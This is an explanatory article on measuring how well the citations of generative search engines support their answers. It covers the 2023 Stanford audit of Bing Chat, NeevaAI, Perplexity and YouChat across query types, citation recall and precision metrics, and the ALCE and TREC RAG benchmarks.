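# Evaluating the cited answers of generative search engines across kinds of question

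## What a cited answer is and what can be measured about it

An answer engine searches the web in response to a question and writes an answer with citations, which are links from parts of the answer to web pages. Examples include ChatGPT search, Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results. Some researchers call these systems generative search engines. A citation implies that the linked page supports the sentence it is attached to, but often the page does not. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), an early audit of four engines, found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. The share varies with the engine, the kind of question and what the researchers count.

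### From question to cited answer

Search engines don't generate an answer for every query. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, AI Overviews appear only where they would add something to ordinary search results, and often they don't appear. A missing answer, called an abstention, complicates comparisons between engines because an engine that skips hard questions will produce fewer bad answers.

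When an engine answers, it rewrites the query, retrieves pages, writes text and attaches citations. The steps can interleave (a system may search again after seeing its first results), but considering each step separately makes errors easier to trace.

Engines rarely search for the user's own words. In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the system sends out several related queries at once, on herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals, and prevention. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a similar process, with narrower queries sent after the first results come in. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, read the data stream behind ChatGPT's answers between March and July 2026. In 1,600 runs of GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast setting, they found no search that matched the user's question word for word.

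Rewriting a question as search queries can change what the engine looks for. When the question was in Chinese, about 70% of those GPT-5.5 Instant runs searched only in English, which presumably makes Chinese pages harder to find. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) put 651 commercial questions about US home internet to a small ChatGPT model and found that 28% of its search queries contained a brand the user had not mentioned. The searches favoured brands the model already tended to recommend. It included a brand in its searches in 67% of cases if it also recommended that brand when asked the question without web access, and in 11% of cases otherwise.

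Retrieval then produces far more pages than the reader sees. In Chen and Koudas's replays, ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited 3. All 22,315 links it cited came from its own searches, so invented web addresses were not a problem for this system. The search results may still omit the best page, and the candidate pages vary between runs. When Jiang and colleagues repeated each question 20 times with GPT-5.5 Instant, 44.5% of the candidate pages appeared in only one run. Because of this variation, Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, treats any single answer as one draw from a distribution.

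An engine can also retrieve a page without opening it, and write its answer from the snippets, or short extracts, shown in the search results. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna, a light OpenAI model, did so in 53.6% of its searches. On August 8, 2026, the researchers asked it whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed the claim, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. Not reading the pages seems to cause a large part of these errors. One open model, Gemma 4 31B, endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the right page among search results, but none of the 50 when the researchers put the page directly into its prompt.

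The text of an answer draws on both the retrieved material and what the model absorbed in training, and a reader cannot tell them apart. Chen and Koudas found that for 46% of the brand mentions ChatGPT made without prompting from the question, no cited page contained the brand's name.

Then come the citations. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) distinguishes three ways of attaching them:

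- Inline: the model produces the citations as it writes, as in Perplexity and ChatGPT search. It can overlook a relevant source.
- Pre-hoc: the system picks passages beforehand and writes only from those. If it picks badly, the damage is done before the first word.
- Post-hoc: the system writes first, and a separate module then looks for pages that fit. An error in the text survives if the module wrongly accepts a page as support for it.

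Google's documentation says its models identify additional supporting pages while generating a response, so a page linked beside an AI Overview may not be the source of its text.

### Four properties of a cited statement

The PayPal answer was false, but its citation led to a real page on the right company's site. Describing such a case requires distinguishing four properties.

Factuality is whether the statement is true, regardless of what its citation contains. "Alex Chriss is the chief executive of PayPal" was true in 2025 and false by August 2026. Checking factuality takes evidence from outside the answer.

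Support is whether the cited page backs the statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "The capital of Germany is Berlin", with citations to two documents. The sentence is true whichever document is cited, but only the document that contains this fact supports it. The other only praises Berlin's nightlife. Researchers measure support more than anything else, largely because anyone can check it by opening the link.

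Faithfulness is whether the system actually used the cited page to produce the statement. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a small open model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then pasted four words of the model's answer into an unrelated plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still there. This shows that the citation followed matching words and so was poor evidence of where the answer came from, though it does not establish the answer's actual source. The same thing happened with roughly one citation in seven on questions drawn from Wikipedia.

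Researchers define a "faithful" citation differently. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the page both influenced the statement and supports it, while Walters and colleagues call one unfaithful when the page contradicts the answer. Here, a citation is faithful if the system used the page to produce the statement, and contradiction is a failure of support. The distinction matters when citations are added after drafting. Saxena and Gaur (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, recommend this method in high-stakes fields because it covers more of the answer with competitive accuracy. Wallat and colleagues regard citations added this way as unfaithful by design. Both can be right, because a page found afterwards may support a sentence without showing how the system arrived at it.

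Source quality means whether the page deserves a reader's trust for the question asked. *SourceBench* (2026) scores pages from 1 to 5 on criteria that include relevance, accuracy and freshness. The article on PayPal's own site was too old to use, even though the site is about as authoritative as a source on PayPal can be.

Each property can occur without the other three. In the invented cases below, either the model writes the answer from what it learned in training and a separate step attaches the cited page afterwards, or the model reads the cited page and misreports it.

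| The only property present | Statement | Cited page |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Canberra is the capital of Australia. | An anonymous blog about Canberra's cafés, with nothing about the capital, attached afterwards |
| Support | Sydney is the capital of Australia. | An anonymous travel blog containing the same mistake, attached afterwards |
| Faithfulness | Sydney is the capital of Australia. | An anonymous blog with the line "Sydney is Australia's largest city", which the model read and garbled |
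| Source quality | Sydney is the capital of Australia. | The Australian government's page on Canberra, attached afterwards |

### The attribution test

"The page backs the statement" is too loose a test for annotators to apply consistently. The usual alternative is "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), a standard that *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines. A statement *s*, interpreted as of time *t*, is attributable to a source passage *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

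Most sentences in an answer cannot be checked against a source on their own. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". The annotator has to read this as "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released". A passage that gives his birth date (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) then supports the sentence, even though it doesn't state his age. If the annotator can't work out what a sentence means in context, the sentence fails before anyone looks at the source. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source during this first step because people who can see it tend to use it to clarify a vague sentence without noticing.

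The annotators were told to be strict and to count misleading wording, missing context or a slightly altered detail as failure. Some cases still require judgement. The running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, support a total of 558 for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the annotator knows that these films make up the trilogy. In the PayPal case, "According to this article, Alex Chriss is the chief executive" sounds fine, but two careful annotators might well disagree about whether an old article is evidence about August 2026.

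Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth and source quality to other measures, so a false statement passes their test if the cited page repeats it.

### Citation recall, precision and F1

Liu and colleagues used the test to score whole answers. They split each answer into statements, which in their audit were sentences, and excluded those that made no claim about the outside world, such as a question to the user or a remark by the system about itself. They required a citation for every other statement, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another.

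Citation recall is the share of these checkable statements that their own citations fully support:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{checkable statements fully supported by their citations}}{\text{all checkable statements}}$$

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement to which they are attached. For each citation, annotators choose between full, partial and no support:

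$$\text{precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

*N* is the number of citations in the answer, and *T<sub>fs</sub>* is the number that fully support their statement. *T<sub>ps</sub>* is the number that partly support their statement, counted only when the statement's citations fully support it together and none does so alone. Without *T<sub>ps</sub>*, an engine would lose points for combining two pages that each hold half of the evidence.

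F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. An engine with 100% precision and 10% recall gets an F1 of about 18%, whereas an ordinary average would give 55%.

Here is a small invented answer on the benefits of cycling. Its first sentence adapts an example from Liu and colleagues.

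| Statement | Citations and what the pages contain | Statement fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol. | A: cardiovascular health only. B: cholesterol only. | Yes, by A and B together | 2 of 2 |
| It strengthens the legs and burns 500 calories an hour. | C: leg strength only. | No | 0 of 1 |
| Regular riding also improves sleep. | D: the whole statement. E: nothing relevant. | Yes, by D | 1 of 2 |

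Two of the three statements have full support, so recall is 2/3, or 67%. Of the five citations, D gives full support and A and B count under the rule for partial support, so precision is (1 + 2)/5, or 60%. F1 is 63%.

Suppose page A had also covered cholesterol. The reader would be better off, because one page would confirm the entire first sentence. But B would no longer count, because A suffices alone, so precision would fall to (2 + 0)/5, or 40%, while recall stayed the same. It is defensible not to count a redundant page that supports only part of the sentence, but it means that a drop in precision doesn't always reflect worse evidence.

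A sentence with no citation lowers recall but doesn't affect precision, so an engine that gives a single correct citation has perfect precision. An engine that cited every page on the web for every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

Scoring whole sentences is crude. The calorie figure makes the whole second statement count as unsupported, even though page C supports the part about legs. Some later studies therefore break answers into atomic claims, which are single facts rewritten so that each can be checked alone. Their scores are not directly comparable with sentence-level scores.

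### Why the kind of question matters

Some questions have an answer that an engine can copy from a page. "What is the queen of spain's name", a real Google query in Liu and colleagues' audit, is one. A copied sentence nearly always passes the attribution test, because the page contains it. "How many grammys does beyonce have without destiny's child" is harder, since the engine may have to combine figures from several places. And for "Should wealth be inheritable?", an essay question from an Oxford entrance exam, there is nothing to look up. Pages can support the premises, such as tax rates or what various philosophers argued, but the sentence that actually answers the question is the engine's own synthesis. (It could cite an opinion piece that takes the same side. That would pass the test and tell the reader very little.)

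Liu and colleagues suspect that recall depends mainly on how relevant the retrieved pages are, because engines make statements that no citation supports when no page answers the question directly. Their results fit this explanation, with average recall of 63% on queries that have a short answer and 44% on the essay questions.

Engines also search differently for different questions. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Thinking, a slower setting, searched again at least once in 88% of runs that called for synthesis and in 11% of factual lookups. The gap is very wide, but the exact percentages are unreliable because they had only 30 queries for that setting, unevenly spread.

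A query type is a class of questions that share an information need. The types that matter for comparing engines are these:

| Query type | What the answer requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual lookup | One fact, usually available word for word | what is the queen of spain's name |
| Explanation | Causes or mechanisms in plain language | Why is a circle 360 degrees and not 100 degrees? |
| How-to | Steps that work in the order given | age paper using tea |
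| Debate or essay | Arguments on several sides, and a judgement | Should wealth be inheritable? |
| Expert question | Specialist knowledge, often of recent work | which cancer drugs that target CCR8 are in development |
| News | Events of recent days or weeks | What are the latest discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope? |
| Medical | Information that is safe to act on | can I take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets |
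| Product recommendation | A comparison of options | which bird feeder is the best value |
| Long research task | Many searches and a report of several pages | compare the effects of congestion charges in five cities |

Long research tasks usually go to deep research agents, which search in many steps before they write. The types of question overlap because some describe the form of the answer and others its subject. The ibuprofen question, for example, is medical but also close to a factual lookup, so two studies could reasonably classify it differently.

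## The 2023 Stanford audit: four engines on twelve sets of queries

Between late February and late March 2023, Liu and colleagues collected answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, the chat service of the search company You.com. They left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard, whose answers did not include citations at the time. Answer engines were new then, and Microsoft had just reported 45 million chats in the first month of Bing Chat's public preview.

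None of the four engines exists today in the form Liu and colleagues tested. Neeva closed its search engine on June 2, 2023, according to Search Engine Land's *Neeva is shutting down its ads-free search engine*, and Microsoft (2023) turned Bing Chat into Copilot on November 15. Both changes came before the audit was published in a conference volume that December. You.com now sells web search and access to AI models to developers, according to its home page, *Search and inference for AI*. Perplexity still answers questions with citations, but with newer models. The scores are therefore no help in choosing an engine, but they are still useful for studying query types, because the same engines answered all twelve sets of queries under the same grading rules.

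### How the researchers built the sets

The audit used 1,450 queries, with 150 in each of five sets and 100 in each of the other seven. A recurring worry was that an engine might find the page a question came from and copy it. Its citations would then look excellent, but the score would be weak evidence of how the engine handles a question nobody has answered yet.

Two of the query sets came from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, where people ask for explanations in lay terms. The first used an existing collection of posts made before July 2018, so an engine could retrieve the original thread and repeat its answers. To prevent this in the second set, the researchers watched the forum and sent each new question to the engines as soon as somebody posted it, before any search engine could have indexed the thread. They didn't try to exclude other pages on the same subject.

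WikiHow needed a different fix. When the researchers entered the titles of its illustrated how-to articles, the engines largely copied or paraphrased WikiHow. So the researchers had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, rewrite each title as a keyword query, turning "How to Cut An Avocado" into "cut avocado". This safeguard is weaker than live collection, since the WikiHow article is still online and a decent search engine may well find it from the keywords.

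Two of the sets contained questions that no web page obviously answers. One consisted of essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford, such as "What are the functions of fashion?" The other consisted of debate questions that text-davinci-003 generated. The researchers turned 100 propositions from an existing debate collection into questions by hand ("Vaccination must be made compulsory" could become "Should vaccines be mandatory?"). They showed the model ten of these at a time and asked for more until they had 150 new ones, then filtered out inappropriate content. Real users may phrase debate questions less neatly than the model did.

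The other seven sets came from NaturalQuestions, a collection of real Google queries paired with answers from Wikipedia. A "long answer" is a paragraph, a list or a table, and a "short answer", if there is one, is a brief piece of text inside it that answers the query directly. Each of the three formats gives two sets, one with short answers and one without, and queries with no answer on Wikipedia make up the seventh. For example, "How many episodes are there in quantum leap" has a short answer in a table, while "Michael jordan career high against every nba team" has a table but no short answer, because no single cell answers the query.

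The most informative part of the design is the comparison between Google queries that have a short answer and those that don't, because the two groups differ mainly in that respect. Essay questions and Google queries differ in many ways, including subject, length and phrasing, so it is harder to tell which difference affects the results.

### Who graded the answers

The researchers saved the first complete response each engine gave to each query, nearly 5,500 answers in all. They recruited 34 annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, after a trial in which each candidate graded five answers and received personal feedback. Each answer went to one annotator for grading.

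Annotators first saw each answer without its citations and rated, from 1 to 5, how fluent it was and how helpful and informative it seemed. They then unticked sentences that needed no citation. Finally, they opened the cited pages, judged how well these supported the remaining sentences and, where they could, pasted in the passages they had relied on. An answer with citations took about four minutes to grade, and the researchers paid $1 for it. Annotators probably searched for the relevant passage and skipped the rest, since four minutes isn't long for checking several web pages.

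To measure consistency, the researchers had three annotators grade each of 250 answers. Pairs of annotators agreed on 94.6% of judgements about whether a sentence needed a citation, 82.0% about whether a citation supported its sentence, and 82.2% about whether several citations together supported a sentence. These rates are respectable, though two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree half the time. Random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of judgements, but a shared tendency to be too strict or too lenient would push every engine's score in the same direction, so the comparisons between engines are more reliable than the absolute scores.

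Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) raise a related doubt in *AttributionBench*, which used the audit's published annotations and six other datasets to test automatic graders. Of 321 cases where GPT-3.5 disagreed with the human label, they traced about 27% to a difference in what each had seen. The model got only the extracted evidence, whereas the annotators had seen the whole page and had often already graded the preceding sentences. Their point is that annotators can agree with one another while relying on something outside the recorded evidence, not that a quarter of the labels are wrong.

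### Results by kind of query

Averaged over the four engines, citation recall was 51.5% and citation precision 74.5%. About half of the sentences that needed support had it, and about one citation in four failed to support its sentence. The averages for each set were as follows:

| Query set | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Perceived usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Souls essay questions | 44.3 | 67.8 | 4.38 |
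| Generated debate questions | 47.9 | 70.3 | 4.43 |
| Reddit explanations, old | 48.5 | 73.2 | 4.45 |
| Reddit explanations, live | 46.0 | 71.3 | 4.39 |
| WikiHow keywords | 52.5 | 78.7 | 4.48 |
| Google, paragraph with short answer | 65.9 | 81.5 | 4.62 |
| Google, paragraph only | 59.7 | 78.7 | 4.60 |
| Google, list with short answer | 63.5 | 76.4 | 4.68 |
| Google, list only | 53.9 | 74.5 | 4.58 |
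| Google, table with short answer | 60.8 | 74.2 | 4.55 |
| Google, table only | 47.1 | 71.1 | 4.49 |
| Google, no answer on Wikipedia | 53.4 | 73.5 | 4.52 |

Recall depends more on the query than precision does, ranging over almost 22 points compared with about 14 for precision. YouChat's very low recall pulls down every average in the table, but the pattern holds without it. Average recall for the other three engines is 58% on the essay questions and 77% on Google queries with a paragraph and a short answer.

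An engine's success seems to depend less on whether a question is factual than on whether some page already contains the answer in a form the engine can copy. The Google queries that have only a table as their answer are factual, yet their average recall of 47.1% is slightly below that of the debate questions. They also produced the least fluent answers of any set. The engines had to combine several cells or pages, and according to Liu and colleagues they often strung together facts that were merely related to the question. For all three formats, recall was between 6 and 14 points higher when a short answer existed.

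The researchers suggest that recall rises with the relevance of the retrieved pages. That explanation fits these numbers, but the researchers did not measure relevance. Answer length could also explain part of the gap. They note that answers to short-answer queries are generally shorter, and an engine that stops after one well-sourced sentence has fewer chances to add an unsupported one.

Recall was 2.5 points lower on the live Reddit questions than on the old ones, and precision was 1.9 points lower. Recall fell by 5 points for NeevaAI and almost 7 for Perplexity, but did not fall for Bing Chat. This is roughly consistent with some engines having had a little help from the old threads, but the two sets also contained different questions, which alone could explain a drop this small. The small drop suggests that copying from the source thread did not greatly raise the scores on old questions.

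Recall on the WikiHow set may look better than it should because of a grading rule. Under the annotation guidelines, commands such as "Pick up the ball on the floor" contain nothing to verify, and how-to instructions are mostly commands. Taken literally, the rule removes an uncited step such as "soak the paper in tea" from the calculation, whereas the interface automatically kept any sentence that had a citation. The size of the effect depends on how literally the annotators took the rule, which can't be determined from the published averages.

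### Results by engine

The averages also hide four very different engines:

| Engine | Abstention (%) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | F1 (%) | Fluency (1–5) | Perceived usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | under 0.5 | 58.7 | 89.5 | 70.9 | 4.40 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 22.7 | 67.6 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 4.43 | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | under 0.5 | 68.7 | 72.7 | 70.6 | 4.51 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | under 0.5 | 11.1 | 63.6 | 18.9 | 4.59 | 4.62 |

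Bing Chat's citations usually supported the sentences they were attached to, but about four in ten of its checkable sentences lacked full support. Perplexity and NeevaAI supported a larger share of their sentences, but more than a quarter of their citations did not support the sentences they were attached to.

YouChat was close to being an uncited chatbot. Its recall was 3.0% on the old Reddit questions and 31.6% on its best set. Axios' *Chat-based search flunks the "show your work" test* (2023) reported that it provided citations for barely one answer in ten, but this misreads the 11.1% figure, which is the share of its sentences that had full support. An answer could contain citations and still leave most of its sentences without any.

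NeevaAI's abstentions came from its layout. It showed a generated answer above ordinary search results, so it could leave the answer out and still give the user those results. A chat window has no such fallback, and Liu told Axios that it would make no sense for Bing Chat to ignore some of a user's messages at random. NeevaAI did not outperform the other engines on the queries it answered, even though it skipped more than a fifth of the total.

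Three of the engines were almost tied on overall F1, with Bing Chat nominally first, but the leader varied by query set. Perplexity had the highest F1 on the WikiHow queries and on all six Google sets with an answer on Wikipedia. Bing Chat led on the essay questions, both Reddit sets and the Google queries without an answer on Wikipedia, and NeevaAI narrowly led on the debate questions. Some of these leads were large. Perplexity scored 76.0% on WikiHow queries to Bing Chat's 65.4%, while Bing Chat led by 68.4% to 62.3% on essay questions. For anyone choosing between these two in 2023, the kind of question they usually asked would have been a better guide than the overall score.

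### Do accurate citations make answers less useful?

In the audit, the engines with more precise citations were rated less useful. Bing Chat had the highest precision and the lowest usefulness rating, while YouChat had the lowest precision and the highest usefulness rating. Across the engines, the correlation between precision and perceived usefulness was −0.96, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. Liu and colleagues conclude that answers that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations. In Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu goes further and says that people should be most suspicious of the most convincing statements.

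They suspect copying is the cause. A copied sentence is nearly always supported by the page it came from, whether or not it answers the question. Their example is the essay question "Is cooperation or competition the driving force guiding the evolution of society?" The search results were mainly about biological evolution. Bing Chat copied from them, so its citations were accurate but its answer was irrelevant. An engine that departs from its sources can address the question asked, but it may write things that no source contains.

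The researchers used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap in wording, to compare each supported sentence with the evidence that annotators had pasted in. Bing Chat had the highest overlap, at 44.1, followed by NeevaAI (30.0), YouChat (28.6) and Perplexity (22.3). Engines with more overlap tended to have higher precision, with a correlation of 0.80.

Both correlations rest on four data points, one for each engine. Even with so few, a correlation as strong as the first, 0.96 in either direction, would arise only about 4% of the time if precision and usefulness were unrelated. But that correlation depends heavily on Bing Chat. Without it, the correlation weakens to −0.78, and three unrelated points would produce one at least that strong about 43% of the time. The evidence on copying is weaker still. Without Bing Chat, the correlation between overlap and precision changes sign, to about −0.4,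 because Perplexity copied least of the remaining three engines and still had the highest precision among them. Both patterns therefore depend largely on Bing Chat, which copied a lot, cited accurately and got lower usefulness ratings, but also differed from the other engines in its model, its style and presumably much else.

A bigger problem with applying the result to individual answers is that the relation reverses within each engine. Across the twelve query sets, those with higher precision tend to have higher usefulness ratings, with correlations of about 0.25 for Bing Chat, 0.37 for NeevaAI, 0.68 for YouChat and 0.77 for Perplexity. This doesn't prove that accurate citations make an answer more useful, since easy questions probably raise both scores. But the −0.96 correlation describes differences between four products, so it gives Perplexity users, for example, no reason to distrust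 its more helpful answers. A proper test would compare answers by the same engine to the same kind of question, which anybody could do with the researchers' published annotations.

Bing Chat's results give some support to the copying hypothesis. Its precision stayed between 86.8% and 92.9% across the query sets, while its usefulness ratings varied much more, from 4.09 on live Reddit questions to 4.63 on Google queries with a list and a short answer. An engine that copies should show this pattern, because its citations would support its statements whatever the question, but its answers would be useful only when somebody had written a passage that fits.

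Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, tested the trade-off more directly by varying the amount of copying while keeping the sources fixed. They first had GPT-4 answer questions mostly in word-for-word quotations from supplied passages. GPT-4 then rewrote each answer three times, as a paraphrase with the same content, as a shorter version that could draw conclusions from the quotations, and as a freer version with added information. Human annotators graded the results for 480 questions, including Google queries and medical questions.

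Answers became more useful as they relied less on quotation. When the question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted answer listed facts about both films and both directors but gave no yes or no, while the shorter rewritten version began with "No". This part of the copying hypothesis is well supported.

Precision, however, stayed between 95% and 100% in all the versions. Worledge and colleagues attribute this to the system choosing its sources first and then writing from them. Precision was significantly lower when GPT-4 answered without sources and a separate tool added citations later. If they are right, an engine can reword freely without citing badly, and the trade-off in the 2023 audit came from how those engines worked. But their test was more lenient, because they counted a citation as precise if it supported at least one claim in the sentence,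 whereas the audit gave credit for partial support only when the citations together covered the whole sentence. Some of the decline that Liu and colleagues saw might not show up on the looser measure.

Recall, which Worledge and colleagues call coverage, fell as the text became freer, most sharply once GPT-4 could add information not in the quotations. It was 43.4% for the answers with citations added later. People also took over 40% longer to verify a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one. On this evidence, the drawbacks of more useful answers are mainly unsupported sentences and slower checking, and much less the irrelevant citations that the audit's correlation suggests.

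The annotators rated usefulness before they saw any citations, so neither YouChat's missing citations nor Bing Chat's accurate ones affected the ratings. The ratings measure how useful an answer looks to someone who hasn't checked it. This fits the researchers' concern about readers who never click on a link, but the ratings are less informative about readers who do.

### Limits of the design

The researchers graded whole sentences because they knew of no clear definition of a single claim, and because text is easy to split into sentences consistently. Under this method, one detail can fail a whole sentence, and citations whose position is ambiguous are handled poorly. A marker after the second of two sentences may be meant for both, but the audit credits it only to the sentence that contains it. An engine that puts its citations at the end of a paragraph therefore loses recall, even if the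 cited pages contain everything it wrote.

Liu and colleagues also stress that they measured whether cited sources supported the answers, not whether the answers were true, so many of YouChat's uncited sentences may have been correct. They argue that truth is hard to judge for all but the simplest claims, whereas a citation lets readers check the source and decide for themselves. They accept that readers may not check, and for those readers the truth of the answer matters more than anything the audit measured.

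Each engine answered each query once, with no follow-up questions. Answer engines can retrieve different pages when asked the same question again, as Jiang and colleagues later found with ChatGPT, so a second run would have produced somewhat different scores. Averaging over 100 or 150 queries reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. The 2.5-point difference in recall between old and live Reddit questions could easily be due to chance, but the 22-point difference between essay questions and the easiest Google queries is much too large for chance to explain.

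## Benchmarks with a fixed document collection: ALCE and the TREC RAG track

Nobody can repeat the Stanford audit, because its engines have changed or closed and the web has changed too. A test can be repeated if every system answers from the same stored collection of documents. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), the first reproducible benchmark of this kind for cited answers. Earlier work had relied on commercial search engines, whose results other researchers can't reproduce, and on expensive human graders.

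These benchmarks test research pipelines rather than products. A retriever picks passages from the stored collection, and a language model uses them to write a cited answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). ALCE dates from the same year as the Stanford audit, and the models Gao and colleagues tested are long out of date, but later benchmarks borrowed from its design.

### ALCE's three kinds of question

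Gao and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of three existing datasets and cut the stored documents into passages of 100 words.

| Dataset | Kind of question | Example | Stored documents | Measure of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Ambiguous factual question | When did the US break away from England? | Wikipedia on December 20, 2018 (21 million passages) | Share of the reference short answers that appear word for word |
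| QAMPARI | Question with a list as its answer | Which films have Gong Li in their cast? | The same | Share of listed items that are right, and share of right items listed |
| ELI5 | Explanation | How do student loans affect getting a mortgage? | Sphere, a filtered web crawl (899 million passages) | Share of three reference claims that the answer contains |

The first example is ambiguous because the US declared independence in 1776 but Britain signed the Treaty of Paris in 1783, and a full answer gives both dates. For the lists, an answer with five correct items gets full marks on the second measure, since people often want only a few examples. A language model generated the reference claims for ELI5, and they may not cover every good explanation. Because each dataset has its own measure, scores of 40% on one and 20% on another don't show which is harder.

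Correctness needs its own score because a system can easily get high citation scores without answering the question well. Gao and colleagues tried a system that returned the first two sentences of the top passage and cited that passage. Its citations were almost perfect, but its answers left out most of the requested information.

### Scoring citations by removing them

ALCE replaces the human annotator with an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. The function φ(*P*, *s*) is 1 if the model predicts that the passages *P*, joined together, entail the statement *s*, and 0 otherwise. A statement *s* that cites the set of passages *C* counts towards citation recall when *C* isn't empty and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1.

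For citation precision, the model tests each passage *c* alone and then tests what remains without it. The citation is irrelevant if both of these hold:

$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the statement by itself and the other citations support the statement just as well without it. A citation counts towards precision if it isn't irrelevant and its statement has full support. Two passages that each support the whole statement both count, because Gao and colleagues think readers may welcome a second source, such as for medical advice.

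When cited passages partly overlap, the rule can reject two citations even though the sentence needs one of them. Suppose the earlier sentence, that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, cites page A, which covers only the heart, and page B, which covers only cholesterol. Both citations count because removing either one breaks the support. If the sentence also cites page F, which covers only the heart, the test rejects both A and F, because either can be removed while the other remains. Precision falls from 100% to 33%. Under the Stanford rule, all three citations would count, since each gives partial support and together they cover the sentence.

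Gao and colleagues checked ALCE's automatic scores against human annotators. On ASQA, ChatGPT's citation recall was 74.7% according to the annotators and 75.3% according to ALCE. On ELI5, the figures were 50.8% and 52.8%. The match was looser on individual judgements, where the entailment model agreed with the annotators on 85.1% of decisions about recall and 77.6% of those about precision.

ALCE's average scores diverge from the annotators' when a system optimises for the automatic score. In one variant, ChatGPT wrote four answers and the system kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On ASQA, this raised ALCE's recall figure by 8.6 points but the annotators' by only 4.6. On ELI5, the annotators' figure rose by 8.9 points, close to ALCE's 10.2.

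### Results by dataset

Citation recall differed far more between datasets than between the stronger models:

| Citation recall (%) | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 5 passages | 73.6 | 20.5 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4, 20 passages | 73.0 | 27.4 | 48.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, 5 passages | 62.9 | 15.1 | 38.3 |
| ChatGPT without passages, citations added afterwards | 26.7 | 10.0 | 15.5 |

List questions did worst, although they are purely factual. This fits the Stanford audit, where Google queries whose only answer was a table scored about as badly as debate questions. ALCE treats every list item as a statement, and only 20.8% of the items ChatGPT named were right. A passage is unlikely to support a wrong item, such as a film that Gong Li wasn't in, so citation recall is probably low largely because so many items are wrong. That would explain why citation recall and the share of correct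 items are within about three points of each other for both OpenAI models when they read full passages.

The last row shows that answers can be more factual but less well supported by their citations. Without any passages, ChatGPT covered more of the reference claims on ELI5 than it did with them (18.6% against 12.0%), but the citations added afterwards supported few of its sentences. Gao and colleagues read the outputs and found that irrelevant passages had distracted the model, which lowered its coverage. They attributed the weak support to the model often writing correct text from memory that resembled no retrieved passage.

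With a fixed collection, researchers can also tell whether an answer is missing because retrieval didn't find it or because the model left it out, which they can't do in a live audit. On ASQA, the top five passages contained 56.8% of the reference short answers, and ChatGPT's text contained 40.4%. So retrieval missed about 43 of every 100 answers, and the model left out at least another 16 that were in the passages. It may have left out more, since some of the answers it gave could have come from its training data.

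In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of the field, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) counted nine studies that had reused ALCE and found only one other benchmark that had been used more than once.

### The TREC RAG track

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams submit systems for the same tasks and trained assessors grade them. Its RAG track began in 2024. Teams answer in at most 400 words and support each sentence with citations to passages in MS MARCO V2.1, a stored collection of about 113 million web passages. They may use their own search system and split documents as they like, but they must map their evidence back to the stored passages so that all teams cite from the same set of texts.

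In one version of the track's task, teams do their own retrieval. In the other, the organisers give every team the same ranked list of passages, so that differences between answers come from the writing.

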